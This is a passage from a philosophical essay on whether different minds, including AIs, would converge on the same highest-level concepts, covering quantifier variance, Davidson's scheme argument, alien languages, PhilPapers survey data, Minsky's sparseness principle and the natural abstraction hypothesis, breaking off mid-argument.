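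Eli Hirsch developed this into a view called quantifier variance, which holds that "there is" has several possible meanings. They all obey the same basic rules, so "Ann is a potter" always implies "there is a potter". In *Quantifier Variance*, Hirsch and Warren describe a modest form of the view, that there are languages which give "there is" these different meanings, and a strong form, which adds that none of these languages is metaphysically better than the rest.

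On this view, each person in Putnam's example speaks truly in their own language, and we can translate between the two:

| Language with sums | Language without sums |
|---|---|
| There is something made of a and b. | a and b both exist. |
| There are seven objects. | There are seven ways to choose one or more of a, b and c. |
| There is a table. | There are particles arranged like a table. |

Rossberg explains that Hirsch wants to keep the idea that the world makes statements about existence true or false, and that he applies quantifier variance only where no observation could settle the matter. Hirsch is therefore not a relativist about facts. Whether unicorns exist, for example, is still a question for zoologists. And just as calling a horse's tail a leg does not give the horse five legs, switching to a language in which "there are no tables" is true would not change the furniture.

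Sider points out, though, that philosophers who argue about tables reject the translations. The one who believes in tables says that a table is something in addition to the particles, and that the translation leaves it out. By contrast, when two people argue about whether geese live by the bank, and one means a riverbank and the other a place that keeps money, the argument ends as soon as somebody explains this. Sider concedes that the philosophers' rejection does not refute Hirsch, because people can talk past one another without being able to tell.

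### A language for the dispute

Sider replies in two stages. He first supposes that one possible meaning of "there is" matches the structure of the world and the others don't. Lewis thought a word is more likely to have a meaning if that meaning is natural, so a word can refer to a natural kind even when people use it somewhat inaccurately. For example, "fish" might not have included whales even when many people called whales fish. If naturalness matters enough, both people in Putnam's example already mean the same thing by "there is", and at least one of them is wrong.

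Suppose instead that the attraction is weak, and that "there is" in English means whatever best fits the way people ordinarily talk. Then, Sider says, philosophers should stop debating in English and speak a new language, which he calls Ontologese. They introduce its quantifier as follows:

1. It obeys the usual rules of inference for "there is".
2. Ordinary uses of disputed sentences, such as "there are tables", have no influence on its meaning.
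3. It covers everything, with no tacit restriction like the one in "there's no milk", which usually means that there is none in the fridge.
4. If there is a highly natural meaning that fits these conditions, that is what it means.

People who speak Ontologese can then ask whether there are three objects or seven. If the fourth condition picks out a single meaning, that question has a single correct answer.

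Hirsch answered that the trick doesn't work, because we explain Ontologese in ordinary language and his original arguments apply to the words of the explanation too. The fourth condition, for example, contains both "there is" and "natural meaning", and we can ask whether those have a privileged meaning. Sider replied that he wanted to give realists a position from which to resist the arguments of Carnap's followers, not to convert those followers. He accepts that Carnap's followers might be right if there are no joints for words to match.

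That description of the argument seems fair, because the fourth condition begins with "if", so nobody can show that "there is" has a privileged meaning by introducing Ontologese. Similarly, a jeweller might decide that "jade" will mean whatever single mineral the green stones in the shop are made of. But jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so the decision wouldn't give the word the single meaning the jeweller wanted.

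Sider's other argument, that every serious theory uses quantifiers, doesn't show whether there are three objects or seven either, because people who count sums and people who don't both use quantifiers and follow the same rules of inference. The success of physics shows that we need some way to say "there is". It would favour one meaning only if physics worked better with sums than without them, or the reverse. However, Sider is right that his opponents also make a large claim about how much structure the world has when they say that no meaning of "there is" is better than any other. We can't check that claim by observation either.

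### A scheme beyond translation

Putnam's two people can at least understand each other. It might seem that there could also be minds whose concepts are so different that we could never translate what they say. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that this idea makes no sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People whose languages translate into each other share a conceptual scheme, so a completely different scheme would need a language that we couldn't translate at all.
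2. Philosophers say that a scheme either organises the world or fits our experience.
3. To organise something is to arrange its parts, as we might arrange the shirts and shoes in a closet. If the other language sorts things that we can also pick out, then we can begin to translate it.
4. A scheme that fits all experience, past and future, is simply one that is true. So a different scheme would have to be largely true and yet untranslatable.
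5. But we have no grip on what it is for a sentence in another language to be true apart from translation. "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and we get the second half of that by translating the first.

Davidson also considers languages that we can only partly translate. Suppose a visitor points at a dolphin and says "fish". The visitor may believe that dolphins are fish, or may use "fish" for anything that swims. To interpret the visitor at all, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true, and we can often make sense of the remark either way. So there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs.

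Davidson also rejects the idea that everyone shares a single conceptual scheme. If saying that schemes differ makes no sense, then neither does saying that they are all the same.

The fifth step is the weakest. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson argues that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own. But something can exist without our being able to recognise it. Gäb (2018), in *Realismus und unübersetzbare Sprachen*, holds that untranslatable languages are possible, although we could never identify one.

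Davidson's argument may also be a problem for Putnam. *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content* (2025) argues that Putnam's position is largely unsatisfactory because it is committed to the division between a scheme and what it organises. Davidson's argument is less of a problem for Hirsch, because his rival languages are translatable by design.

### Languages without nouns or verbs

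Matti Eklund's work on alien languages offers a way to argue against Davidson. In *Three Kinds of Alienness*, Eklund (2024) describes an explorer who returns from a distant planet whose inhabitants have successful science and advanced technology. Their language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and none of our grammatical or logical categories fits its words. The explorer learns the language by living among them and teaches some of them ours. They learn when to say our sentences but can't believe that any of the sentences are true, because they find it incredible that reality could contain objects that have properties.

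In the story, the explorer has good reason to think this is a language, although nobody can faithfully translate it. Davidson's followers could ask how the explorer knows its sentences are true, or even that they are sentences. The inhabitants' technology is some evidence, since they presumably couldn't build it without being right about a lot.

Eklund defines one language as alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of expression with different kinds of meaning. For example, modern logic with "all" and "some" is alien relative to a simpler logic that can only join whole sentences with words like "and" and "or". A language is thoroughly alien if its sentences consist of unfamiliar kinds of expression instead of familiar ones. A few untranslatable words would not be enough. The language in a story by Jorge Luis Borges that has a verb "to moonate" but no word for the moon would not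 qualify either, because it still uses verbs, as Eklund points out in *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*.

In the book reviewed in *Alien Structure* (Mahant, 2025), Eklund argues that alien languages are possible by asking whether it wouldn't be a miracle if all possible languages were familiar to us. This makes it plausible that some alien languages are possible, but Eklund admits it doesn't show that thoroughly alien ones are.

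It is also hard to give a convincing example of an alien language. The words of such a language might all be of one type, with sentences like "Socrates Plato". If we explain that this means Socrates is related to Plato in some way, we have just said it in English, and the language looks like a familiar one written differently. Without an explanation, nobody has a reason to think the sentence means anything. Eklund regards this as a difficulty with examples and not as a strong argument against alien languages.

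In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) argues that human languages can represent anything that any language can. Suppose that angels use the word "flurg" for something we have no category for. We could let "F" refer to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund objects that "F" would only refer to the thing and, unlike "flurg", would not display its structure. Richardson replies that a symbol's structure depends on how we read it. We could read the letter A as saying that Socrates is wise, with the crossbar standing for Socrates and the rest of the letter for wisdom. Similarly, we could match the parts of our new expressions to the parts of the angels' expressions. We might still lack the mental equipment to understand the angels directly, as we understand a friend, without working out what each sentence means.

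### What follows for a correct top level

If Lewis and Sider are right, Altair's first claim, that a correct top level exists, has a clear meaning and could well be true. But the correct concepts might be just a few from logic and physics, with purpose, person and value left out. People who used these worldview concepts in their most basic account of reality would then be mistaken. The worldview concepts could still be natural to some degree, as being metallic is, and we could still ask whether one concept of a person is more natural than another.

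There could also be several equally good lists. "All cats are black" means the same as "it is not the case that some cat is not black", so we can start with either "all" or "some" and define the other. This is consistent with Altair's view, since concepts that can be translated into each other count as convergence.

On Carnap's view, the claim that one set of highest-level concepts is correct is neither true nor false until somebody says what the concepts are for. The gist ontology for businesses and a physicist's coordinates already suit different purposes, which counts against the claim we could make instead, that one framework works best for every purpose.

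Putnam's view is a bigger problem for Altair, because it applies to the abstract concept of an object, which Altair calls "profoundly objective". On his view, even if every competent mind had some concept of an object, there would be no fact about whether sums are objects. Hirsch agrees that no way of counting is privileged, but his translations still allow minds that count differently to converge. If Hirsch is right, minds could agree at the top level even if no single set of concepts is correct.

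Davidson gives a reason to expect that any mind we can understand will share a great many of our concepts and beliefs. This doesn't support the claim that one correct set of concepts exists, since he would not call the shared concepts the one correct scheme.

Eklund thinks the answer depends on how reality relates to familiar and alien languages, and he describes three possibilities. One kind of language may represent reality better than the other, in which case a correct top level exists but may contain neither objects nor properties. Reality may have both the structure that familiar languages reflect and the structure that alien languages reflect, so a complete top level would need the categories of both. Or reality may have neither kind of structure, and both kinds of language may describe it equally well.

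## Are most people wrong about the highest level, and could they do better?

Altair guesses that most people get the highest level wrong but could get it right. The argument for widespread error is that worldviews contradict one another and none is held by a majority, so most people must be at least partly wrong. We can roughly check whether any worldview is held by a majority.

### A count by religion

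Demographers count religious affiliation rather than worldviews. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) estimates affiliation in 201 countries and territories from more than 2,700 sources, mostly censuses and surveys.

| Affiliation | Share of world population, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Christian | 28.8% |
| Muslim | 25.6% |
| None | 24.2% |
| Hindu | 14.9% |
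| Buddhist | 4.1% |
| Other religions | 2.2% |
| Jewish | 0.2% |

Suppose each row is one worldview. Most people are then wrong whichever row is correct, because no row includes half of all people. If the Christian worldview is correct, 71.2 per cent of people are wrong, and if the Buddhist one is correct, 95.9 per cent are.

But the rows are not really worldviews. Pew Research Center's *Many Religious 'Nones' Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs* (2025) covers people with no religion in 22 countries. In Brazil, 92 per cent of them believe in God, compared with 10 per cent in Sweden. In the United States, 29 per cent of adults have no religion, but those who also reject God, an afterlife and anything spiritual beyond the natural world make up only 8 per cent of adults. Many people in the "none" row are closer in belief to their religious neighbours than to atheists.

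The religions also overlap. Christianity, Islam and Judaism, which together account for 54.6 per cent of people, all teach that one God created the world. If that is true, most people belong to a religion that is right about one of the largest questions, even if most of them are wrong about other things.

Whether most people are wrong about the highest level depends on how finely we divide worldviews. Probably no two people agree about everything, in which case at most one person alive has an entirely correct worldview. That would make Altair's claim true but uninteresting. If we ask a single yes-or-no question, at least half of the people who take a side must give the same answer, and that answer may be right.

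Altair's claim is more interesting if the highest level consists of several questions. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, 60 per cent of people are right about each, and nobody's answer to one affects their answer to another. Then only about 0.6 per cent of people (0.6¹⁰) are right about all ten. Real answers do affect one another, so the true share would probably be higher, but most people could still get the highest level wrong as a whole while doing fairly well on its parts.

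Another weak point in the argument is that some conflicts between worldviews may be only verbal, as Hirsch thinks disputes about sums are. One person may call a feeling on a mountain spiritual and another may call it awe, without disagreeing about anything. But not all the conflicts are verbal, because someone who expects to meet dead relatives again really does disagree with someone who doesn't.

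Some concepts may also have no correct version. If value is a projection of people's standards, as Sider suggested beauty might be, two people can value different things without either being wrong. But anyone who thinks the world itself fixes what is valuable would be mistaken, and that could well be most people.

Finally, affiliation figures measure membership and, roughly, belief, whereas Altair's guess is about the concepts people rely on. Most Christians and Muslims rely on the concepts of God, soul and purpose when they explain the world, so they may well agree at this level. Whether they are right depends on whether God and souls exist, which we can't learn by counting adherents.

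### What philosophers think

Philosophers have spent more time on these questions than most people, so we might expect them to agree more. David Bourget and David Chalmers tested this with the PhilPapers Survey in 2009 and 2020. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers to take the survey, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least 10 of another 60. They could accept an answer, lean towards it, combine answers or reject the question.

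The sample is narrow. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and 80 per cent described themselves as analytic philosophers, which is the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities. The survey had no questions from non-Western traditions. Here are some of the results, counting people who accept an answer together with people who lean towards it:

| Question | Most popular answer | Alternatives |
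|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 52% | No, 32% |
| Is there a God? | No, 67% | Yes, 19% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism, 59% | Yes, but it is not compatible, 19%; no, 11% |
| Are there objective moral truths? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% |
| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | No, 42% | Yes, 38% |
| Is the meaning of life objective? | No, it is subjective, 33% | Yes, 32%; life has no meaning, 16% |
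| Are a statue and its clay one thing or two? | Two, 42% | One, 30% |
| When do several things make up a further thing? | Sometimes, 35% | Always, 27%; never, 8% |

The remaining philosophers gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or that the question was unclear. The last two questions, about the vase and Putnam's three individuals, were among the 60 that not everybody answered. Neither has an answer that at least half of the philosophers accept.

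Only 54 per cent favour classical logic, and 26 per cent favour some non-classical logic. This is weaker evidence against Altair's confidence about logical concepts than it looks, because the best-known non-classical logics mainly change the rules for "not" and "if". Hardly anyone wants to change the rules for "and", which is Altair's example.

Suppose the most popular answers about the mind, God, free will and morality are all right. Then at most 52 per cent of these philosophers are right about all four, because only 52 per cent think the mind is physical. If the four answers were independent, the share would be 0.52 × 0.67 × 0.59 × 0.62, or about 13 per cent. But theists are much less likely than atheists to think the mind is physical, so the answers aren't independent and 13 per cent is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that most experts get at least one of these four very general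 questions wrong, even on the assumption that favours them most.

Bourget and Chalmers compared similar groups of leading departments to see how opinion had changed since 2009. Support for the view that the mind is physical rose from 56.5 to 57.4 per cent, atheism from 72.8 to 74.2, compatibilism about free will from 59.1 to 62.8, and moral realism from 56.4 to 59.9. At that rate, support for a physical mind would reach 90 per cent in about four hundred years, though a change of one point may just be noise. People who took part both times had mostly kept their views. Researchers have since given the survey to AI systems too.

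### Why philosophers have not converged

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions to anything like the extent that scientists have. He doesn't deny that they have made progress of other kinds. His argument has two premises:

1. There has been much less convergence on the big questions of philosophy than on those of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.
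2. If so, there has also been much less convergence on true answers to them.

The second premise could fail if scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods, but Chalmers thinks that is unlikely. To support the first, he compares two lists of problems. David Hilbert listed 23 open problems in mathematics in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) still finds no convergence on the big questions, despite long-term growth in philosophical publishing.

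Chalmers's explanation is that almost every argument for a strong conclusion in philosophy has a premise that opponents can reject without much cost. The argument from zombies is a good example. In philosophy, a zombie is a being physically identical to a person but with no experiences at all. The argument runs:

1. We can conceive of zombies.
2. If we can conceive of zombies, zombies are possible.
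3. If zombies are possible, the physical facts about us don't settle whether we have experiences, so the mind is not entirely physical.

In the 2020 survey, 16 per cent of philosophers said zombies are inconceivable, and so rejected step 1. Another 37 per cent said zombies are conceivable but not possible, and so rejected step 2. Only 24 per cent said zombies are possible. The argument has made philosophers' disagreements more precise without resolving them.

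One popular explanation for why philosophers lack premises that everyone accepts is that once people find a reliable method for answering a question, it leaves philosophy and becomes part of a science, as happened with physics and psychology. Chalmers thinks this is partly right, but psychologists have not solved the problem of how mind and body are related, so we still need to know why it is so hard to solve. He also considers the explanations that some questions have no objective answer, that some disputes are only about words, and that human minds are badly suited to philosophy. He thinks each explains part of the lack of agreement and that nobody has a full explanation.

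Which explanation is right matters for Altair's guess. If the trouble is with human minds, AIs with different or better minds might converge where people have not. But more intelligence won't help if the questions have no answers or if no evidence bears on them.

Stoljar is more optimistic in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*. He argues that philosophers have solved many old problems, but we don't notice because new problems on the same topics have replaced them. For example, René Descartes held that matter is simply extension, that is, taking up space. We understand extension well enough from geometry to see that thinking isn't a form of it, so Descartes concluded that the mind is not material. Philosophers and scientists later decided that matter is something that fills space, and that they had to investigate to find out what that something is, so Descartes's argument no longer worked.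 Philosophers today still argue about mind and matter, but they are working on a different problem.

Matter is a worldview concept, so this is good evidence that people can improve such concepts. But the improvement removed a bad reason for thinking the mind isn't physical. It didn't show that the mind is physical, and a third of philosophers still think it isn't. Stoljar replies that problems like this consist of claims that can't all be true, so solving such a problem always means giving up at least one of them.

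LSE's talk abstract *Are Philosophers Absurd?* suggests looking for progress in small research communities rather than in the profession as a whole. Finding it there would make it more reasonable to rely on such a community's conclusions. But if two communities reach opposite conclusions, we still need some way to choose between them.

Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, questions whether philosophers should want to converge. She imagines a large community of philosophers who have long agreed about nearly all the basic questions, and she thinks most of us would suspect that something had gone wrong. She concludes that either convergence is a sign of a defect, or our present methods are so crude that they could never produce philosophical knowledge. If our methods are that crude, two thousand years of failure are weak evidence of what people or AIs could do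 with better ones.

### Why mistakes can last

People usually drop a concept when it leads them to expect the wrong things. Someone who classed death caps as edible mushrooms would soon learn of the mistake by getting sick after eating one. But a mistake about the highest-level concepts may not change what anyone expects.

Bayes' rule for updating beliefs shows why this matters. To compare two worldviews after an observation, we multiply the old odds by how much more probable one worldview made the observation than the other did:

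new odds = old odds × (probability on worldview A ÷ probability on worldview B)

Suppose a vet puts the odds that illness has a purpose at four to one. If every sick goat has the same chance of recovery under both worldviews, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether a goat lives or dies, so the odds are still four to one at the end of the vet's career.

A small difference in predictions takes a long time to notice. Suppose goats recover 51 per cent of the time, as the worldview without purpose predicts, while the worldview with purpose predicts 50 per cent. A vet who started at four to one in favour of purpose, saw one sick goat a day and kept perfect records would need about 7,000 goats, or 19 years, to reach even odds on average. An AI with a million veterinary records could detect the same difference almost at once. But if the two worldviews made exactly the same predictions, more records would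 not help it decide between them.

People can also protect a worldview by changing another belief instead. If a goat dies after its owner prays for it, the owner may decide that God had another purpose. A worldview can be worth keeping for reasons other than accuracy, such as comfort or the company of people who share it.

None of this shows that people are wrong. It shows only that getting through ordinary life successfully is poor evidence that they are right.

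### Concepts that people may never have

The correct concepts might also be ones that humans cannot form. Thomas Nagel defends this possibility in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He asks us to imagine a world where everybody has the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old. They can talk and reason, but none of them could ever understand Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, which are still true of their world. If one of them guessed that there were truths none of them could grasp, the guess would be correct. Nagel sees no reason why we couldn't be in the same position relative to some other kind of mind. He uses the example to reply to Davidson, because it shows what it would mean for there to be truths beyond our own concepts.

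Colin McGinn argues that we really are in that position about consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to a grasp of that property. Rats are closed to much that monkeys understand, and monkeys to much that we do. McGinn accepts that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and he argues roughly as follows:

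1. We could form a concept of this property by introspection, by observing the brain, or by inference from what we observe.
2. Introspection tells us about our experiences but nothing about how they depend on the brain.
3. Observation shows us only things in space, such as cells and electrical signals, and this property would not look like anything.
4. When we infer hidden things to explain what we observe in the brain, we only need more physical things, so inference doesn't lead us to it either.

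The fourth step is doubtful. Physicists formed a concept of curved spacetime, which nobody has seen, with help from mathematics that Bernhard Riemann had developed decades earlier for other reasons. Someone might similarly form a concept that connects brains and experiences without first needing it to explain an observation of the brain.

Peter van Inwagen has a more general argument that we are probably not intelligent enough to answer the big philosophical questions. If we were far above the level of intelligence required, we would have made more progress, and it would be a strange coincidence if we were exactly at it. Chalmers replies that we seem to be only just intelligent enough for a vast range of questions in science and mathematics, so it would not be so strange if the same were true of philosophy. He thinks it's an open question whether people are intelligent enough. If they aren't,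 he adds, they could enhance their own intelligence or build artificial minds that might succeed. In that case, AIs might find the correct highest-level concepts, but Altair would still be wrong that people can.

Thomas Hofweber considers the same possibility but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018), he first asks what the limit would be like on the usual assumptions about facts. If there were facts we couldn't represent, we might expect to find gaps, such as events whose causes we couldn't describe. His best explanation for why we don't is the sub-algebra hypothesis, which is that whenever we can represent an event or a fact, we may also be able to represent the event's cause or the fact's explanation (*Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2*, Blog of the APA, 2017).

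Whole numbers work the same way. If we add, subtract or multiply whole numbers, we always get another whole number. Someone who only did these three things would never come across a half and might conclude that there were no other numbers. Similarly, we could go on asking for causes and explanations forever without reaching the facts that we can't represent. We would go wrong only when we tried to describe reality as a whole. Hofweber concludes that this limit would be a reason for humility in metaphysics but not in ordinary inquiry. That is awkward for Altair, because the highest level is where we would go wrong.

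Hofweber also asks whether reality has any such aspects at all, and his answer depends on how talk about facts works. He has argued that "there is a fact that..." usually sums up a long list of alternatives, each stated in our own language. For example, "there is a fact that Ann forgot" means that either snow is white and Ann forgot that snow is white, or grass is green and Ann forgot that grass is green, and so on. On this reading, "there is a fact that we can't state" is false, because we can state every fact on the list. If the sentence were instead about things in the world, as "there is a fish that we can't catch" is, there could easily be such facts.

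Hofweber's argument is ingenious, but Nagel's nine-year-olds could apparently make it in their own language and conclude that nothing was beyond them, even though Maxwell's equations were. And if Hofweber is right, this shows only that our language has the resources to state every fact. A statement could still be too long for anyone to understand, or we might never think of it.

### When a minority is right

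If a few people do have the correct highest-level concepts, the rest of us would need a way to tell them apart from the other minorities who also think they do.

In science, a minority has sometimes been able to show that most people were wrong. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that most eighteenth-century chemists thought was released when things burned. Antoine Lavoisier rejected the theory, and in the 1770s he devised many of the experiments that eventually refuted it. Its defenders kept revising it to fit the results, but by the early 1800s they could no longer do so convincingly. The minority won because both sides accepted that the experiments mattered, but in philosophy people often disagree about what counts as evidence.

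We might ask the experts instead. Among philosophers who chose either theism or atheism in the 2020 survey, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion chose theism, compared with 17 per cent of the others. This might be because studying the arguments leads people to believe in God, or because people who already believe are more likely to choose the subject, and the survey can't distinguish the two. A study that followed students from before they chose a specialism would be more informative.

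The number of people who agree is also less informative than it seems. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, provided each is right more than half the time. If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

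Smith argues that we have no good reason to think philosophers are right more than half the time, because people judge evidence in favour of what they already believe. In one experiment she describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies with opposite results, and each group found the study on its own side more convincing. If philosophers do the same, they will largely end up with the opinions they started with. Smith expects less bias on abstract questions, where few people start with strong opinions. Philosophers also seem to agree less on those questions. In the survey, 67 per cent reject God, but only 42 per cent think that a statue and its clay are two things.

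Philosophers also disagree about what to do when someone equally intelligent and well informed disagrees with you. In the standard example, two friends who have been equally reliable in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Conciliationists such as David Christensen say both should become much less confident until they've checked. Others, such as Thomas Kelly, say it also matters who did the sum correctly, so the friend who did may have good reason to stay more confident.

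Coliva (2024) explains in *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement* that if disagreement with an equal requires us to suspend belief, we risk becoming sceptics about philosophy in general. Conciliationism, the view that such disagreement should make us less confident, may also undermine itself, because equally well-informed philosophers reject it.

The bill is a poor model for disagreements between worldviews, because the friends agree about how to add and can check their answers with a calculator. A Catholic and an atheist disagree about miracles, scripture, the origin of morality and much else, so neither has a neutral record showing that the other is equally reliable. In the 2020 survey, 70 per cent of philosophers said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, someone can hold a mistaken worldview without having reasoned badly.

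*Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* sets out a harsher argument, that if people disagree this much, many of them must be unreliable, and since we can't tell which ones, nobody has justified views about these matters. Chalmers resists this conclusion for individuals. He says he would still know that he was conscious however many of his peers denied it, and that a good argument can give one person knowledge even if others reject it. That seems right, but it doesn't help anyone else decide whom to believe. Someone with the correct highest-level concepts could be justified in relying on them and still be unable to convince someone equally confident in different ones.

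## Why would different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The history of philosophy is evidence only about people. To judge whether AIs or aliens would arrive at the same concepts, we have to argue from more general facts about thinking and the world.

### Ideas with no close rivals

Minsky (1985), a pioneer of AI, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that people and aliens could converse because they would think in similar ways, though he called his arguments very weak. Every mind has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ideas that take few resources to build. Minsky thought that a few of these ideas have no alternatives that take similarly few resources, and that almost any search will therefore find them first. He called this the sparseness principle.

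His evidence came from an experiment with Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that follow a table of rules for reading and writing symbols. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand machines with the smallest tables. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky concluded that any machine that counted in a slightly different way would need so many more rules that a mind would find ordinary counting long before it found the alternative.

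Arithmetic is also difficult to change just a little. Suppose we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number. If we subtract 139 from both, 0 and 6 are also the same, so 4 + 5 equals 3. Mathematicians have uses for such a system, but it doesn't work for counting sheep. If we instead leave out the number 4 and make 2 + 2 equal 5, then 5 has to be even, and once we have repaired everything else, we have only renamed the numbers. Minsky's explanation is that a few rules can have a vast number of consequences, but there are few small sets of rules, so we usually can't find another small set with almost the same consequences.

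Minsky suspected that the concepts of object, cause and goal are isolated in the same way, but he only worked out the case of arithmetic. For objects, he also gave an argument based on learning. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of features. A mind that could only compare whole scenes would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it groups some of the features as a cat, it can recognise the cat in another room tomorrow.

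That is a good reason to think that every capable mind breaks scenes into reusable parts, but a weaker reason to think that they all use the same parts. For example, DOLCE and BFO both have a category for objects, but they treat the vase differently.

Minsky expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variations. He also warned that we can't tell by introspection which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy, but it takes complex machinery in the brain. Purpose and person may also feel like simple ideas because we don't notice the machinery behind them.

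### A science of their own

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought that even science would differ from one species to another. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), he rejects the argument that one world allows only one science, because science depends on both nature and whoever investigates it. Aliens would investigate the same nature, but their science could differ from ours in formulation, subject matter and concepts. *Extraterrestrial Science* adds that we should presume we could not now understand the science of remote aliens, just as we could not understand the science of our own remote future.

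Some of these differences are compatible with convergence. A species that lives under thick ice may know no astronomy and still not be wrong about anything. Two sciences that are formulated differently may also be translatable into each other. Rescher's view is a problem for Altair only if the concepts themselves can't be translated.

Swartz (2001), in *Beyond Experience*, gives an example that seems to show how this could happen. In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger produced a version of quantum mechanics using the mathematics of waves, and Werner Heisenberg produced one using matrices, which are tables of numbers. Swartz imagines two civilisations that each invented only one of these kinds of mathematics. If they exchanged their physics by radio, he thinks, neither would recognise the other's message as mathematics. But physicists soon found that the two versions are equivalent, so the civilisations'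 concepts would be translatable, although they might take a very long time to find the translation.

Swartz also doubts that anyone was bound to discover our science. He thinks another species is about as likely to produce an Isaac Newton as a Beethoven. Nobody before Newton had thought that a falling apple also pulls the Earth upwards. This argument applies less to AIs than to isolated civilisations, because an AI that can try a very large number of ideas depends less on one person's inspiration.

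*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) suggests that aliens with different minds and different starting problems might match all our predictions and still find our concept of a chemical bond arbitrary. On Altair's landscape, they would be on another hill, perhaps a higher one. The physicist Whiteson says in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us* that if alien physics is different, our theories are less objective than we often believe. That seems right if the two can't be translated into each other, but not if they are like Schrödinger's and Heisenberg's versions of quantum mechanics, which can be.

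Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, replies to sceptics about communication with aliens that we need only consider those that build radio or laser transmitters, since we could never hear from any others. Lemarchand argues that anyone who can build a transmitter must share some of our ways of thinking. A similar reply could apply to AIs, since the conjecture is only about sufficiently advanced ones. But building a transmitter doesn't require most worldview concepts; for example, engineers can build the same radio whether or not they believe in souls.

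### The proof for "and"

There is a much stronger argument for one of Altair's own examples. Suppose that Alice and Bob learned to reason in complete isolation from each other. Alice has a symbol ∧ that obeys these rules:

- From A and B together, we can infer A ∧ B.
- From A ∧ B, we can infer A.
- From A ∧ B, we can infer B.

Bob has a symbol & that obeys the same rules. We can now prove that the two symbols are equivalent:

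1. Suppose that A ∧ B is true.
2. By Alice's rules, A is true and B is true.
3. By Bob's first rule, A & B is true.

If we swap the symbols, the same steps take us from A & B to A ∧ B. So Alice and Bob can disagree about a conjunction only if they already disagree about one of the sentences in it. Logicians call this property uniqueness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic*, H. Hiż introduced the topic.

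"And then" is not a counterexample, because it breaks the first rule. If Ann was ill last year and went to Paris last year, it doesn't follow that she was ill and then went to Paris.

Some logical words don't have this property. In minimal logic, a weak system devised by Ingebrigt Johansson, "not A" means "if A, then f", where f is some fixed sentence that has no rules of its own. Alice's f might be "0 = 1" and Bob's might be "the moon is made of cheese". Their words for "not" would then follow the same rules without being equivalent. Under the stronger rules of classical logic, "not" is unique too.

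A similar proof seems to work for "there is", which would count against Hirsch's view that "there is" has several possible meanings. Suppose Alice believes there is something made of a and b, and calls it c. If Bob accepts that c is made of a and b, his own rules commit him to saying that there is something made of a and b. But a follower of Hirsch can reply that c is not a name in Bob's language, so Bob's rules don't apply to it. This reply isn't available for "and", because that proof only requires Alice and Bob to share the sentences A and B.

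Altair's confidence about "and" seems justified. The proof doesn't show that every mind has a word or concept that obeys these rules, but it is hard to see how a mind could reason well without one. Purpose, person and value are different because nobody has written down a short list of rules that everyone who uses these concepts follows.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

For concepts about the world, the main proposal is AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. It predicts that many kinds of minds will converge on the same short, predictive summaries of the world.

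In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, a defender of the hypothesis argues that different minds arrive at the same concepts because reasoning correctly with little computation requires the natural summaries. A mind could predict a cat accurately by simulating every particle in it, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. A bad summary would take much less but give wrong predictions. On this view, each environment has a definite set of natural summaries. Weak minds use only some of them, while highly capable minds can use nearly all.

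The hypothesis also predicts gaps between concepts. If it is true, we shouldn't find a smooth range of minds whose concept of "cat" includes no foxes, a few foxes, a few more foxes, and so on.

### When one mind's concept determines another's

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about part of this hypothesis. They ask when Alice can be sure that her concept can be worked out from Bob's, whatever concepts Bob uses. This question also matters for translation between AIs and people.

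Alice and Bob both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and they agree exactly on how probable every combination of observations is. But each explains the observations using a latent variable, or latent, which is a quantity they don't observe directly. Their latents may be completely different.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two chunks of gas that are far apart in the same sealed container. The gas has had time to settle, so it has the same temperature throughout. Temperature is then a latent that meets two conditions, at least approximately:

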